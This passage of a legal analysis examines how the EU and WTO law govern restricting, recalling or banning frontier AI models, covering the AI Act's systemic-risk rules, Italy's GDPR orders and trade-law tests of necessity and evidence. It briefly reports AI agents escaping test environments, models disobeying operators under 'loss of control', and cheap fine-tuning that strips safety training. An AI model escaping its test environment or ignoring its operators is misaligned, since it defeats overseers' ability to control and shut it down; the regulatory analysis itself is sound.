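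| Exports outside the EU | The Act regulates the EU market | The Dual-Use Regulation applies |

### The dangers in the Act

The safety duties in Chapter V concern "systemic risk", which Article 3(65) defines by three elements:

- The risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the model's reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
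- It can spread at scale across the value chain, for example through the many products that companies build on one model.

The Commission can act on "reasonably foreseeable" harm and does not have to wait for a catastrophe. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the Chinese draft. The developer can contest the classification, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold.

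Recital 110 gives examples of systemic risks, including chemical and biological weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, models that copy themselves and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts and published in July 2025, turns these examples into four categories. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter commit to assessing all four for every model with systemic risk.

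| Category in the Code | What it covers | Standard case |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm | Making it much easier to develop or use such weapons, or increasing the damage they could do | Hosted-model ban |
| Loss of control | People losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | Open-weights ban |
| Cyber offence | Enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyber-attacks, including on critical infrastructure | Export order |
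| Harmful manipulation | Enabling the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour among large populations or important decision-makers | None |

Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission's list of large-scale harms includes threats to fundamental rights.

The Code is voluntary, so the Commission cannot withdraw a model just because it does not meet the Code. The legal basis for a withdrawal is the Act, which requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and secure the models against theft. A provider that does not follow the Code must show that it complies with the Act in another adequate way.

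The definition and the recital in the AI Act already treat loss of control as a danger, so the Commission does not have to link a model's disobedience to health, public order or another accepted interest. A developer could still deny that its model presents that danger or that a recall is necessary.

Less serious failures, such as an open-weight model deleting some users' files, may fall outside the Act's definition of systemic risk. If the Act has fully harmonised model safety, a government also can't use the treaties' open category to restrict the model. The most likely remedies are then in consumer or product safety legislation, which may not cover a company's lost files.

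### From a request for information to a recall

Articles 88 to 93 give the Commission a series of powers, which its AI Office carries out:

1. **Learning of a problem.** The AI Office monitors models itself. A national authority can ask it to act, and a business that builds on a model can complain. A scientific panel of independent experts can send a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level.
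2. **Requesting information.** The Commission can demand documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance. It must state its reasons and a deadline.
3. **Evaluating the model.** After consulting the AI Board, where member states are represented, the AI Office can test the model if the information is insufficient or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It can require access through the API or by other means, including access to source code, and it can appoint outside experts.
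4. **Negotiating.** The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter.
5. **Requesting measures.** Under Article 93, the Commission can ask the provider to comply with certain duties or mitigate a risk. It can also ask the provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

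The Act calls the last step a "request", but refusing it can lead to a fine of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that giving incorrect answers or refusing access to the model can also lead to fines.

The Commission can demand mitigation measures only after an evaluation gives rise to "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. Article 93 does not repeat this condition for restriction, withdrawal or recall. It would be strange if the Commission needed less evidence for a harsher measure, and a recall must be proportionate, like all EU action. The developer can challenge the measure before the EU courts.

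A restriction would work well against a hosted model. For an open-weight model, the Commission can order the provider to stop offering the weights, but the order does not affect copies already downloaded.

The Act also does not exempt the EU from WTO law. If the Commission withdrew an American model from the market and this breached a services commitment, the EU would have to justify the breach on a ground permitted under GATS, most likely the one for enforcing a domestic law.

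### What national authorities can still stop

Under the safeguard procedure in Article 79, a national authority evaluates an AI system if it has sufficient reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. If the system breaches the Act, the authority orders the operator to correct it. If the operator fails to do so, the authority can provisionally ban or withdraw the system within its territory. It informs the Commission and the other member states, and the measure normally counts as justified if none of them objects within three months. If one does, the Commission decides. Article 82 provides a similar route for a high-risk system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous.

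The Act has no equivalent for general-purpose models. Since the 2026 amendments, the AI Office has also had exclusive competence over most systems built by the developer of the underlying model or by a company in the same group. The exceptions include systems used for critical infrastructure and AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The AI Office is therefore responsible for an ordinary chatbot from a French model developer, both as a model and as a system. If a Finnish start-up builds its own chatbot on the French model, the Finnish authority can act against that chatbot, but it can't withdraw the French model from the Finnish market, even if its tests show that the model caused the problem.

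A national authority that suspects the French developer of breaching the Act can send the AI Office a reasoned request to investigate the system. Under the amended Article 75, the AI Office must take "utmost account" of the request, but it has up to four months to confirm that it will act or explain why it won't. The amendment sets no deadline for a final decision, so the process may be too slow for a government that thinks a model is already helping someone grow a pathogen.

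National authorities share enforcement of some of the Act's own bans. One of these, on AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, has applied since 2 December, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The Act contains no comparable ban on systems that help people make weapons.

### National security and military goods

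Under Article 2(3), the Act does not affect member states' competences on national security. Finland could therefore argue that the Act leaves it free to block a model that helps terrorists make a biological weapon, because such a model threatens its national security.

The Court of Justice has not allowed governments to escape EU law merely by citing national security. *La Quadrature du Net* (2020) concerned French and Belgian rules that required telecommunications companies to retain customer data. The Court held that EU privacy law applied to those requirements, although it accepted that a serious threat to national security could justify some of them. It described national security as preventing activities, such as terrorism, that could seriously destabilise a country's basic structures or directly threaten its population.

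A biological attack and a cyber-attack that shuts down the power grid both fit that description. A model that disobeys its operator fits less easily if no hostile person or group is behind it.

The wording of the AI Act gives governments somewhat more room than the privacy law did. It protects national security competences regardless of the type of entity the state entrusts with the task, which helps a government that hires a private company to work for its intelligence service. But a developer ordered to stop serving customers is not carrying out a security task for the state.

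Reading the national security exclusion to cover every threat to public security would also let each government bypass the Commission's exclusive powers over models, because the Act's definition of systemic risk includes such threats. A court would probably accept the exclusion only for a specific threat to the state concerned.

If Finland won this point, the AI Act would not apply to the case, but the free movement rules and the E-Commerce Directive still would. Finland would have to prove that public security required the block.

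Article 346 of the treaty goes further, because it can exempt a measure from all the treaty's rules. It lets a state take measures it considers necessary for its essential security interests, if they are connected with producing or trading arms, munitions and war material. The measures must not harm competition in products not intended for specifically military purposes.

The exemption might cover a model trained to guide missiles, but probably not a general chatbot. In *InsTiimi* (2012), the Finnish armed forces had bought a turntable for electromagnetic measurements without following EU procurement rules. The Court held that a product with civilian uses qualifies only if it was specially designed, or substantially modified, for military purposes, and that the army's intention to use it that way was not enough. A frontier model capable of cyber-attacks would probably not qualify if most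 customers use it for office work. Article 346 also lets a state withhold information about its essential security, which could keep a classified test of a model secret but would not justify the ban itself.

### The derogations in Article 114

The AI Act is based mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU harmonise national laws for the internal market. The same article allows a member state to depart from harmonised rules in three situations.

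Under paragraph 4, a state may keep an existing law to protect the environment or working environment, or for the reasons in Article 36, which include public security and the protection of life and health. These grounds suit laws against catastrophic misuse, but the state must already have had the law when the EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024, and hardly any government had legislated on AI-assisted weapons by then.

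Paragraph 5 allows new laws, but on much narrower grounds. The state must have new scientific evidence about protecting the environment or the working environment, and it must face a problem that is specific to that state and arose after the harmonisation. When the region of Upper Austria tried to ban genetically modified crops, the Commission refused permission, partly because the region had not shown that its problem was specific. The Court upheld the refusal in 2007.

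A government could argue that a released pathogen would damage the environment, for instance by killing livestock or wild animals, but this would be an indirect justification for a law meant to prevent mass murder. The government would also have trouble showing a specific national problem, because a model gives the same answers in every member state. Cyber-attacks and loss of control usually lack even the link to the environment.

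A state that uses paragraph 4 or 5 must notify the Commission, which normally has six months to approve or reject the law. A state that wants to introduce a new law has to wait for the result, and by then the developer may have replaced the model.

Paragraph 10 requires the EU legislature to include safeguard clauses in appropriate cases. These clauses let states take provisional measures for the non-economic reasons in Article 36, subject to EU control. States have this power only where the legislature has included such a clause. The AI Act contains safeguard procedures for AI systems but none for general-purpose models, so a government cannot use paragraph 10 to take measures against those models.

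### Italy's actions against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

Italy has twice restricted a foreign chatbot under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the AI Act leaves intact. On 30 March 2023 the Italian data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It said that OpenAI had not properly informed them, had no legal basis for collecting so much data to train its models, and did not check users' ages. OpenAI then blocked ChatGPT in Italy.

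The service returned on 28 April, after OpenAI had expanded its privacy information, given people a way to object to the use of their data for training, and added an age check. In December 2024 the authority announced a €15 million fine, which OpenAI challenged in court.

The authority issued its second order on 30 January 2025, against the two Chinese companies behind DeepSeek. They had told the authority that they did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to them. The authority found this answer unsatisfactory, ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data and opened an investigation. By then the DeepSeek app had disappeared from the Italian app stores. The order did not stop Italians from downloading the weights, because running the model on one's own computer sends DeepSeek no data.

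Neither order depended on a claim that the model could cause a catastrophe. A data protection authority can block a model only for handling data unlawfully, however harmless or dangerous the model is. The ChatGPT block ended once OpenAI had met the authority's conditions, and the model returned with the same capabilities.

An authority might also find it harder to act alone today. OpenAI had no EU establishment for the service when Italy issued its first order. It has since made an Irish company responsible for its European users' data, so the Irish authority now takes the lead. Under the GDPR, another authority can normally impose only urgent measures, which apply on its own territory for up to three months.

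### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. Its unit for evaluating models had 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The 2026 amendments require "adequate resources" for the AI Office but give no number.

The AI Office almost certainly sent its first requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer for model providers who dealt with the process at first hand, gives that date in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 26 August, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* also reported that the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, had said the Commission had used its new powers that week. A law firm's summary on Mondaq gives 29 August. That date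 may come from a message Virkkunen posted on LinkedIn the following weekend, which Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) mentions.

Some of the requests concerned safety and security, including how developers prevent theft of their models, how much access they give outside testers, and how they monitor models after release. Others, sent to more than 30 companies, concerned copyright and training data.

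On 11 September, after further incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a spokesman for the Commission said it could "in extreme cases" restrict, withdraw or recall models. Cornelißen considers it new for the Commission to publicly link recall to particular incidents. The spokesman did not announce that the Commission would use this power.

The Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their incidents in October and sent more questions on 6 November. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Virkkunen as saying that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reports that the Commission also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices and about reports that new frontier models are harder to monitor.

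The incidents also raise a question about the Act's scope. The Act does not apply to research and testing before a model's release, so some lawyers say it does not cover a model that escapes during a test. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who replied that the Act does apply if the model escapes the test environment and affects the EU market.

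Article 55 gives the Commission some support, because it requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. But that duty applies to providers of models on the EU market, so the Commission's case is easier to make if the company was testing a model it already sold in Europe than if it was testing one it had never released.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. As of early December, no public report showed that the Commission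 had ordered a developer to mitigate a risk, or had restricted, withdrawn or recalled a model.

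## Necessity, alternatives and even-handed treatment

A government with a permitted ground for restricting a model must still show that the restriction is necessary and treats countries even-handedly. WTO tribunals have accepted aims put forward by the United States, the EU, Brazil and Colombia, yet all four lost at least part of a case on necessity or even-handedness.

### The WTO test

Under the general exceptions that matter for AI, a panel first weighs the importance of the interest at stake, the measure's contribution to protecting it, and how severely the measure restricts trade. If the measure still looks necessary, the panel compares it with alternatives that the complaining state proposes. As the WTO Appellate Body explains, an alternative defeats the measure only if it meets three conditions:

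1. It restricts trade less.
2. It gives the defending state the level of protection it has chosen.
3. It is reasonably available, so it can't be merely theoretical or involve prohibitive costs or substantial technical difficulties.

The defending state has to show why an alternative fails only after the complainant names it. In *US–Gambling*, negotiations with Antigua did not count as an alternative because their outcome was uncertain. A developer's promise to build a better filter next year would probably fail for the same reason.

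The second condition gives states a lot of freedom. For example, a state that wants to prevent all kettle scalds can reject a warning label that would prevent only nine in ten. *The meaning of ‘necessary’ in GATT Article XX and GATS Article XIV* (2007) calls the weighing of costs and benefits a myth. It argues that the Appellate Body had stated a balancing test but never applied it, because the Body also let members choose their own level of protection.

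A few weeks after that article appeared, the Appellate Body partly clarified the weighing stage in *Brazil–Retreaded Tyres*. It held that an import ban that contributes only marginally to its goal is not necessary, even if the state wants to reduce the risk as far as possible.

### The EU test

Under the proportionality test, EU courts examine whether a measure is suitable for its aim, whether the state pursues that aim consistently, and whether a less restrictive measure would achieve it equally well.

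Scotland's minimum price for alcohol shows how courts compare a restriction with milder measures. The drinks industry argued that higher taxes would protect health with less harm to trade. In December 2015 the Court of Justice held that the minimum price was contrary to EU law if less restrictive tax measures were possible, and added that a tax might bring extra benefits, according to European Sources Online's *CJEU Case C-333/14*. It left national courts to decide whether such measures were possible. In 2017 the UK Supreme Court upheld the minimum price, because a tax would have raised prices for all drinkers without targeting the cheap, strong alcohol that did the most harm. For a similar reason, a filter that stops curious teenagers but not a trained biologist would be a poor alternative to restricting an AI model.

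In *Gambelli* (2003), Italy restricted foreign bookmakers while encouraging its citizens to bet with licensed operators, which brought in public revenue. The Court of Justice held that a state that does this cannot justify its restrictions by the need to reduce gambling. A government that blocks a foreign model over biological risk while promoting an equally dangerous domestic one is open to the same objection.

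WTO law deals with this kind of inconsistency mainly under the opening clause, after the state has shown that its measure is necessary. In EU law, inconsistency can make the measure unsuitable from the start.

The two systems also differ on who must identify a milder measure. At the WTO, the complaining government must propose one. According to Scottish Legal News' *Minimum unit pricing prevails as Supreme Court dismisses Scotch Whisky Association appeal*, an EU court must examine objectively whether the state's evidence supports the measure and whether a milder one could achieve the aim. The article adds that the Court of Justice appears to weigh the competing interests when it considers milder measures, whereas a WTO panel weighs them beforehand.

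### How Brazil justified its tyre ban and still lost

The European Communities, as the EU was then known at the WTO, challenged Brazil's ban on imported retreaded tyres and argued that Brazil had to calculate how many waste tyres the ban would prevent. The WTO Appellate Body disagreed. It accepted a chain of reasoning without figures:

1. Without imported retreads, Brazilian drivers would buy new tyres or tyres retreaded in Brazil.
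2. New tyres last longer than retreads, and retreading a used Brazilian tyre gives a second life to something that would otherwise be waste.
3. Either way, Brazil would have fewer waste tyres, and so less exposure to mosquito-borne disease and tyre fires.

The panel had checked these steps against evidence, such as evidence on whether Brazilian companies could retread enough local tyres. The Appellate Body said that estimates would have strengthened the panel's findings but were not required. Because an import ban is "as trade-restrictive as can be", it must be apt to make a material contribution to its aim. The state can show this with past data, projections, or qualitative reasoning from hypotheses that it has tested and supported with evidence. The Appellate Body recognised that some preventive measures, such as those against slow-developing diseases, take time to show results.

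This helps a government that fears an attack nobody has yet carried out. To defend the hosted-model ban, it could argue that people who want a biological weapon often lack expertise, that the model supplies some of it, that the block stops most of them from using the model, and that they cannot get the same help elsewhere. It would need evidence for every step, and the last is often the hardest to prove.

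The European Communities proposed several alternatives, including landfill, incineration and recycling. The tribunals rejected them because each carried its own risks or could deal with only a limited number of tyres. Measures that Brazil was already taking did not count as alternatives either, since they worked alongside the ban. Similarly, a state that already requires companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA could argue that this screening complements its model ban and cannot replace it.

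Brazil lost because its import ban had two exceptions. Brazil allowed imports of certain retreaded tyres from countries in Mercosur, the South American trade bloc, after Uruguay won a case before a Mercosur tribunal. Brazilian courts had also issued injunctions that let local companies import used tyres and retread them, although foreign companies could not export retreads made from the same tyres to Brazil.

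The panel had excused the Mercosur exception because few tyres entered under it and Brazil was obeying a binding ruling. The Appellate Body reversed this finding, holding that discrimination is arbitrary or unjustifiable if the reason for it has no connection with the measure's aim, or works against that aim even slightly. The exception failed this test because mosquitoes can breed in a retreaded tyre from Uruguay just as they can in a European one.

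A government that bans a model over biological risk could exempt vetted vaccine laboratories, as long as it treated local and foreign laboratories alike, because that exception is based on risk. It could not admit an equally dangerous model from another country just because the two countries had signed a trade agreement.

### Alternatives to banning a model

The complaining state will usually propose some combination of five alternatives. The table ranks them by how well they are likely to protect people while keeping the model available.

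| Alternative | Rank for hosted access | Rank for open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking dangerous functions | 1: can come close to a ban if the filters hold | 4: users can remove most safeguards |
| Verified users | 2: strong when combined with filters | 5: one leaked copy defeats it |
| Monitoring | 3: can stop long attacks, but may miss a single harmful answer | 3: possible at companies that host the model, but not on private machines |
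| Staged release | 4: gives testers time, but does not protect anyone after full release | 1: works if the weights are still unpublished |
| Accepting tests done elsewhere | 5: replaces a second test, not a safeguard | 2: useful before publication if the tests cover versions without safeguards |

A filter on dangerous biology restricts trade very little, because most customers would never notice it, but some users will find ways around it. A state that tolerates almost no risk could argue that the filter gives less protection than the state has chosen. The complainant would reply that people can get around a ban too, and that the filter only has to contribute as much to the state's objective as the ban would. The result would depend on how often each measure fails.

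Another weakness arises when a provider lets customers fine-tune a hosted model. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites an experiment in which researchers undid GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training through OpenAI's own service, using ten examples and spending less than $0.20. That model is several generations old, but the complaining state will probably have to include limits on fine-tuning in its proposal.

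Verified access works best as an addition to filters. Everyone could use the filtered service, but only vetted laboratories could use the full one. Identity checks on every user would restrict trade more and still miss an attacker with a borrowed account. Monitoring suits cyber-attacks because they usually take many steps. It works less well if one answer about a pathogen is enough to cause harm.

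Accepting a foreign test protects people only if the test covered the same danger at least as strictly as the state's own test would. In the EU, mutual recognition already pushes states towards accepting such tests. The case for accepting a foreign test instead of restricting a model is strongest when the state's only objection is that the model lacks its national certificate.

The ranking changes for open weights because the developer loses control when it publishes them. Gomes reports a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that a few dozen training examples can remove safeguards within minutes, so a filter gives much less protection than it does on the provider's servers. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is harder to reverse, but someone could still put it back. The best alternative is to offer hosted access first and publish the weights only after testers have examined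 the model with its safeguards removed. The complainant cannot propose this for weights that are already public.

The open-weights ban has one promising alternative once the weights are published. The state fears that the model will ignore its operators, so it could require them to run the model in an isolated environment with a reliable means of shutdown. This rule could achieve much of what a ban would, because most operators don't want the model to ignore them either and so have a reason to comply. It would do almost nothing against a user who wants to build a weapon.

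Gomes prefers controls built into the chips, which could verify what the chips are running and limit large unapproved workloads, but acknowledges that older hardware and verification at scale remain problems. A panel would probably consider this alternative theoretical for now.

Gomes also argues that a ban may push people towards tools that nobody supervises. In a 2025 Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 per cent suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. The survey is evidence that people ignore workplace bans, but it is little help in judging whether an attacker could evade a national one.

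### When a similar model is available

A ban only helps to the extent that people cannot do the same harm with another model:

**Benefit of a ban = risk with the model − risk with the best substitute still available**

Suppose a state fears that someone will use a foreign hosted model to cause an epidemic. In this example, attackers use the most helpful model they can get. The figures below are invented and give the yearly risk in chances per 10,000. A filter would reduce the foreign model's own risk from 10 to 3.

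| Best substitute | No restriction | Ban | Filter | Benefit of ban | Benefit of filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older, weaker model | 10 | 2 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Comparable open-weight model | 10 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 |

If the only substitute is an older model, the ban works slightly better than the filter, and a state that has chosen a very low level of risk can insist on the extra protection. If a comparable open-weight model is available, attackers switch to it, and the benefit of the ban falls from 8 to 1. The filter then works just as well as the ban and restricts trade less, so the ban is unnecessary.

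Evasion weakens the ban further. If a quarter of attackers get around the block and the rest use the older model, the ban leaves a risk of 4 (a quarter of 10 plus three-quarters of 2). The filter still leaves 3, because it also applies to customers who connect through another country.

Gomes relies on a broader version of this argument, that one country's restrictions are unlikely to contain open-weight models because people can copy them across borders. The US AI Diffusion Rule exempted closed models weaker than the best open ones, apparently based on part of the same reasoning. But the argument holds only if the substitute is comparable in the dangerous ability. An open-weight model that writes software as well as the restricted model may be much less help with developing a pathogen.

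The state can reply that partial protection still counts. If an epidemic would kill a million people, reducing the yearly risk by 1 in 10,000 would save 100 lives a year on average. The Appellate Body has not set a numerical threshold for a material contribution, and a panel would hesitate to call that reduction marginal if good evidence supported the figures. The state would then have shown that the ban contributes something, but not that it is necessary, since the filter in this example would save the same 100 lives.

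Delay is a better argument for a ban. Suppose the comparable open-weight model appears one year after the ban begins. The ban would reduce the risk by 8 in the first year and by 1 in each of the next two, a total of 10 over three years. If the open-weight model had been available from the start, the total would have been 3. The state could use the extra year to stock medicines or improve DNA screening. This argument supports a temporary ban with a review date more strongly than a permanent one.

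The state could also restrict the substitute. Brazil's ban on retreaded tyres complemented its ban on used tyres, and the Appellate Body judged it as part of that wider policy. A state that blocks a hosted model and forbids companies to host a comparable open-weight model can make a similar argument, though private copies would remain.

If a country wants to ban a model because people might lose control of it, a good substitute can strengthen the case for the ban. Ordinary users want a model to do useful work and gain nothing when it disobeys. If they can switch to an equally capable model that follows instructions, the ban removes most of the risk and they lose little.

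### Origin, nationality and capability

A ban based on country of origin is hard to defend, even though it is easy to enforce. If a state excludes all models from one country because some could help with biological weapons, it also excludes that country's harmless models and still admits dangerous ones from elsewhere. Under *Brazil–Retreaded Tyres*, the reason for the distinction must relate to the ban's aim, and a developer's nationality is a poor indicator of whether its model could help with biological weapons.

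A developer's country of origin can matter for other dangers. A state may fear that a foreign government could order the developer to weaken its safeguards or hand over its customers' data. That fear would be a relevant reason to treat that country's developers differently, but the state should still consider whether an independent local operator would solve the problem.

A rule that covers every model able to give a certain kind of dangerous help is much easier to justify, because it restricts models based on the danger they pose. Every local model might still fall below the threshold, a problem Chander raises about size thresholds. The state can answer that it would treat a local model of the same capability identically, but that answer is much weaker if it set the threshold just above its best domestic model without a safety reason.

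A state will have serious difficulty justifying restrictions on foreign models if equally capable domestic ones remain on sale. In *Conegate* (1986), British customs officers had seized inflatable sex dolls from Germany as obscene, although companies could lawfully make and sell such goods in the United Kingdom. The Court of Justice held that the United Kingdom could not rely on public morality to exclude them. The court injunctions in Brazil similarly favoured local companies, and the fact that judges rather than ministers had created the exception did not help Brazil's case.

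The state might say that it can inspect a domestic developer's logs and order changes within hours, but has no such power over a foreign developer. This reason relates to safety, although applying it even-handedly would require the state to admit any foreign developer that offers the same access and accepts the same orders.

The export order distinguishes between customers by nationality. If it bars every foreigner, it denies the model to a Canadian hospital while leaving it available to an American criminal. A rule based on checks of each customer would be easier to defend under a general exception, which the exporting state needs mainly if model weights are goods.

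### Trading only with certified countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a system that would deliberately restrict trade by country. An International AI Organization would certify whether each state regulates AI to an agreed minimum standard. Participating states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains embody AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop exporting specialised chips to those countries. *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification* (Harack, 2024) distinguishes a basic version, in which states choose whether to impose these restrictions, from a strong version, in which states must write the restrictions into law before being certified.

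This approach comes partly from aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration can bar a country's airlines if that country does not meet international safety standards. The precedent shows that such pressure can work, but GATS does not apply to air traffic rights, so the precedent is little help in judging whether WTO law would allow similar restrictions on AI.

In their appendix, Trager and colleagues argue that the restrictions would probably pass the necessity test as long as they were effective, because their aim is important and they would follow internationally agreed standards. They accept that the result depends on the design. An agreed standard would make it harder to accuse one state of inventing a rule to protect its own companies, but this part of the argument applies only once states have agreed on one.

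The breadth of the import ban is a problem. As worded, the proposal could keep out a kettle because its maker used a model from an uncertified country to design the handle, although excluding the kettle would do nothing directly to prevent an epidemic. Supporters could argue that the ban works indirectly, by giving governments a reason to regulate their developers. *Brazil–Retreaded Tyres* leaves room for this argument, but the state imposing the ban would need evidence that the pressure works. A ban limited to frontier models and services built on them would be easier to defend.

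The more basic difficulty is that the organisation would certify countries, not developers. In *US–Shrimp*, the United States excluded shrimp from uncertified countries even when the boats that caught it had used the same methods as American boats. The WTO Appellate Body found this difficult to reconcile with the aim of protecting turtles. A careful developer in an uncertified country would be in the same position as those boats.

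*US–Shrimp* records that American guidelines at one stage let in shrimp declared as caught with turtle-safe equipment, even from countries that could not be certified. States could similarly admit individual models from uncertified countries if they pass the same tests as models from certified ones. That would improve the states' legal position but reduce the pressure on governments to join, and creating that pressure is the proposal's main purpose.

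Trager and colleagues could answer that a hosted model differs from a catch of shrimp because its developer can change it after the test, so its safety depends partly on a competent regulator in the developer's home country. This is a good reason to demand continuing supervision, but the importing state or an independent inspector might be able to provide it. The argument is weaker for open weights, because a tested file does not change unless somebody modifies it.

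Another risk of the strong version is that a state might defend a trade restriction by arguing that the restriction was required to keep its own certificate. Brazil's duty to obey the Mercosur tribunal did not justify discrimination, and neither would a duty under a certification scheme unless the distinction itself served safety. Participating states would repeat Brazil's mistake if they exempted an uncertified ally for diplomatic reasons.

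## How much proof of danger the law requires

A state that restricts a frontier model usually has to prove a danger that has not yet hurt anyone. How hard that is depends on who bears the burden of proof, and so loses a point when the evidence is too weak, and on the standard of review, which is how far a tribunal re-examines the state's judgement. Neither WTO law nor EU law requires certainty, but under most of the rules a state needs more than a sincere concern.

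### Who has to prove what

At the WTO, the complaining government must first make a prima facie case of a breach, meaning enough evidence and argument to win unless the restricting state effectively refutes it. If the restricting state then relies on a general exception, it must make a prima facie case that the exception applies, which the complainant must then refute.

| Rule | Who has to begin | What that side has to show |
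|---|---|---|
| General exceptions in GATT and GATS | The restricting state | A danger to a listed interest, and that the measure is necessary |
| TBT Agreement, Article 2.2 | The complaining state | That the rule restricts trade more than necessary |
| Security exceptions in GATT and GATS | The restricting state | That a listed circumstance exists, and which security interest it is protecting |
| EU free movement law | The restricting state | A real risk to a permitted interest, and that the measure is proportionate |
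| AI Act, mitigation measures under Article 93 | The European Commission | "Serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk |

Suppose the state that imposed the hosted-model ban gives a panel test results in which the model gave correct, detailed help with growing a pathogen. The developer's government must then respond with evidence, for example that the testers made mistakes or that a filter now blocks those answers. The developer's assurance alone that its model is safe would probably not be enough. But if the banning state submits only a minister's statement that the model is dangerous, the developer's government can win on this point without proving that the model is safe.

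### EC–Hormones: why doubt alone is not enough

The leading WTO ruling on how to judge evidence of danger is *EC–Hormones* (1998). The European Communities had banned meat from cattle treated with any of six growth hormones. The United States and Canada complained under the Agreement on Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures (SPS), the WTO treaty on food safety and animal and plant health. That treaty normally requires a state to base a health measure on a risk assessment.

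The European Communities wanted the panel to defer to its scientific judgement. The WTO Appellate Body rejected total deference, but it also thought panels poorly suited to redo a government's investigation. A panel has to make "an objective assessment of the facts". In a 2008 sequel to the dispute, the Appellate Body explained that this means checking that the science comes from a respected and qualified source, that the work is rigorous, that the reasoning is coherent, and that the results support the measure. The panel does not carry out its own risk assessment.

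The ban failed because the evidence did not match the danger. Four findings matter for AI:

- **Theoretical uncertainty.** Science can never prove that a substance will not harm anyone, so this leftover doubt is not a risk that a state can rely on.
- **General studies.** The European Communities had studies showing that the hormones could cause cancer. The studies did not examine the residues in meat from treated cattle.
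- **A lone estimate.** One expert estimated that, out of every million women, one would get breast cancer from eating such meat. He had not studied the residues himself, and his estimate could not outweigh specific studies that found the hormones safe if farmers used them properly.
- **Missing data.** There was almost no evidence on one hormone, MGA. The United States and Canada declined to submit assessments they knew of, which they described as proprietary and confidential. The European Communities still lost on MGA, because it had no risk assessment.

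A government that argues that a catastrophe can't be ruled out is relying on theoretical uncertainty. A paper showing that language models can explain biology is too general, like the cancer studies, because the government needs evidence about the specific model it is banning, in the form customers receive. The finding on MGA suggests that a tribunal may not hold a developer's secrecy against the developer, so a government would do better to give its safety authority a legal right to test the model before any dispute begins.

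Other parts of the ruling help the restricting state. A risk assessment does not have to show a minimum level of risk, and it can cover dangers that laboratories cannot measure. The state can also rely on an assessment by another country or an international organisation. So a small country without its own testing institute could use results from a British or American one, provided they support the measure it has chosen.

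The European Communities also argued that some farmers would ignore the rules on using hormones and that inspectors would have trouble catching them. The panel refused to count this as part of the risk. The Appellate Body called the refusal a legal error, because a state may assess all such dangers to health, whatever their immediate origin. This did not help the European Communities, because it had never properly assessed how much abuse there was or what harm it could do.

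The case for restricting an AI model often rests entirely on misuse. Under *EC–Hormones*, a state may take account of users who bypass a model's safeguards, and the developer's government cannot rebut this by arguing that the model is safe when people use it as intended. But the state needs some evidence of how easily people can use a bypass and what they could do with it, not just proof that one exists.

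*Free Trade and Health Protection Measures*, a commentary on the case, argues that the Appellate Body weakened the check that objective science could have provided. The criticism has some basis, since the ruling lets a government act on a minority scientific view and consider dangers that arise outside the laboratory. But the European Communities lost even under this looser test, so the evidence must still address the specific danger the measure is meant to prevent.

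### EC–Asbestos: minority opinions and risks without numbers

*EC–Hormones* concerned the SPS Agreement, which does not apply to AI models. In *EC–Asbestos* (2001), the Appellate Body applied parts of the *Hormones* reasoning to GATT's life and health exception, which could apply to model weights if they count as goods. The GATS exception has almost the same wording, so a panel would probably treat a hosted model similarly.

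France had banned chrysotile asbestos, and Canada, which exported it, complained. Canada argued that the panel should have quantified the risk. It also said that where scientists disagreed, the panel had to decide which side had the weight of the evidence.

The WTO Appellate Body disagreed on both points. It held that a state may describe a risk in words or in numbers. The panel had examined what kind of danger asbestos posed. The diseases included two cancers, lung cancer and mesothelioma, and scientists had found no safe level of exposure. A state may also rely in good faith on a "divergent, but qualified and respected, opinion", so it does not have to follow the majority of scientists.

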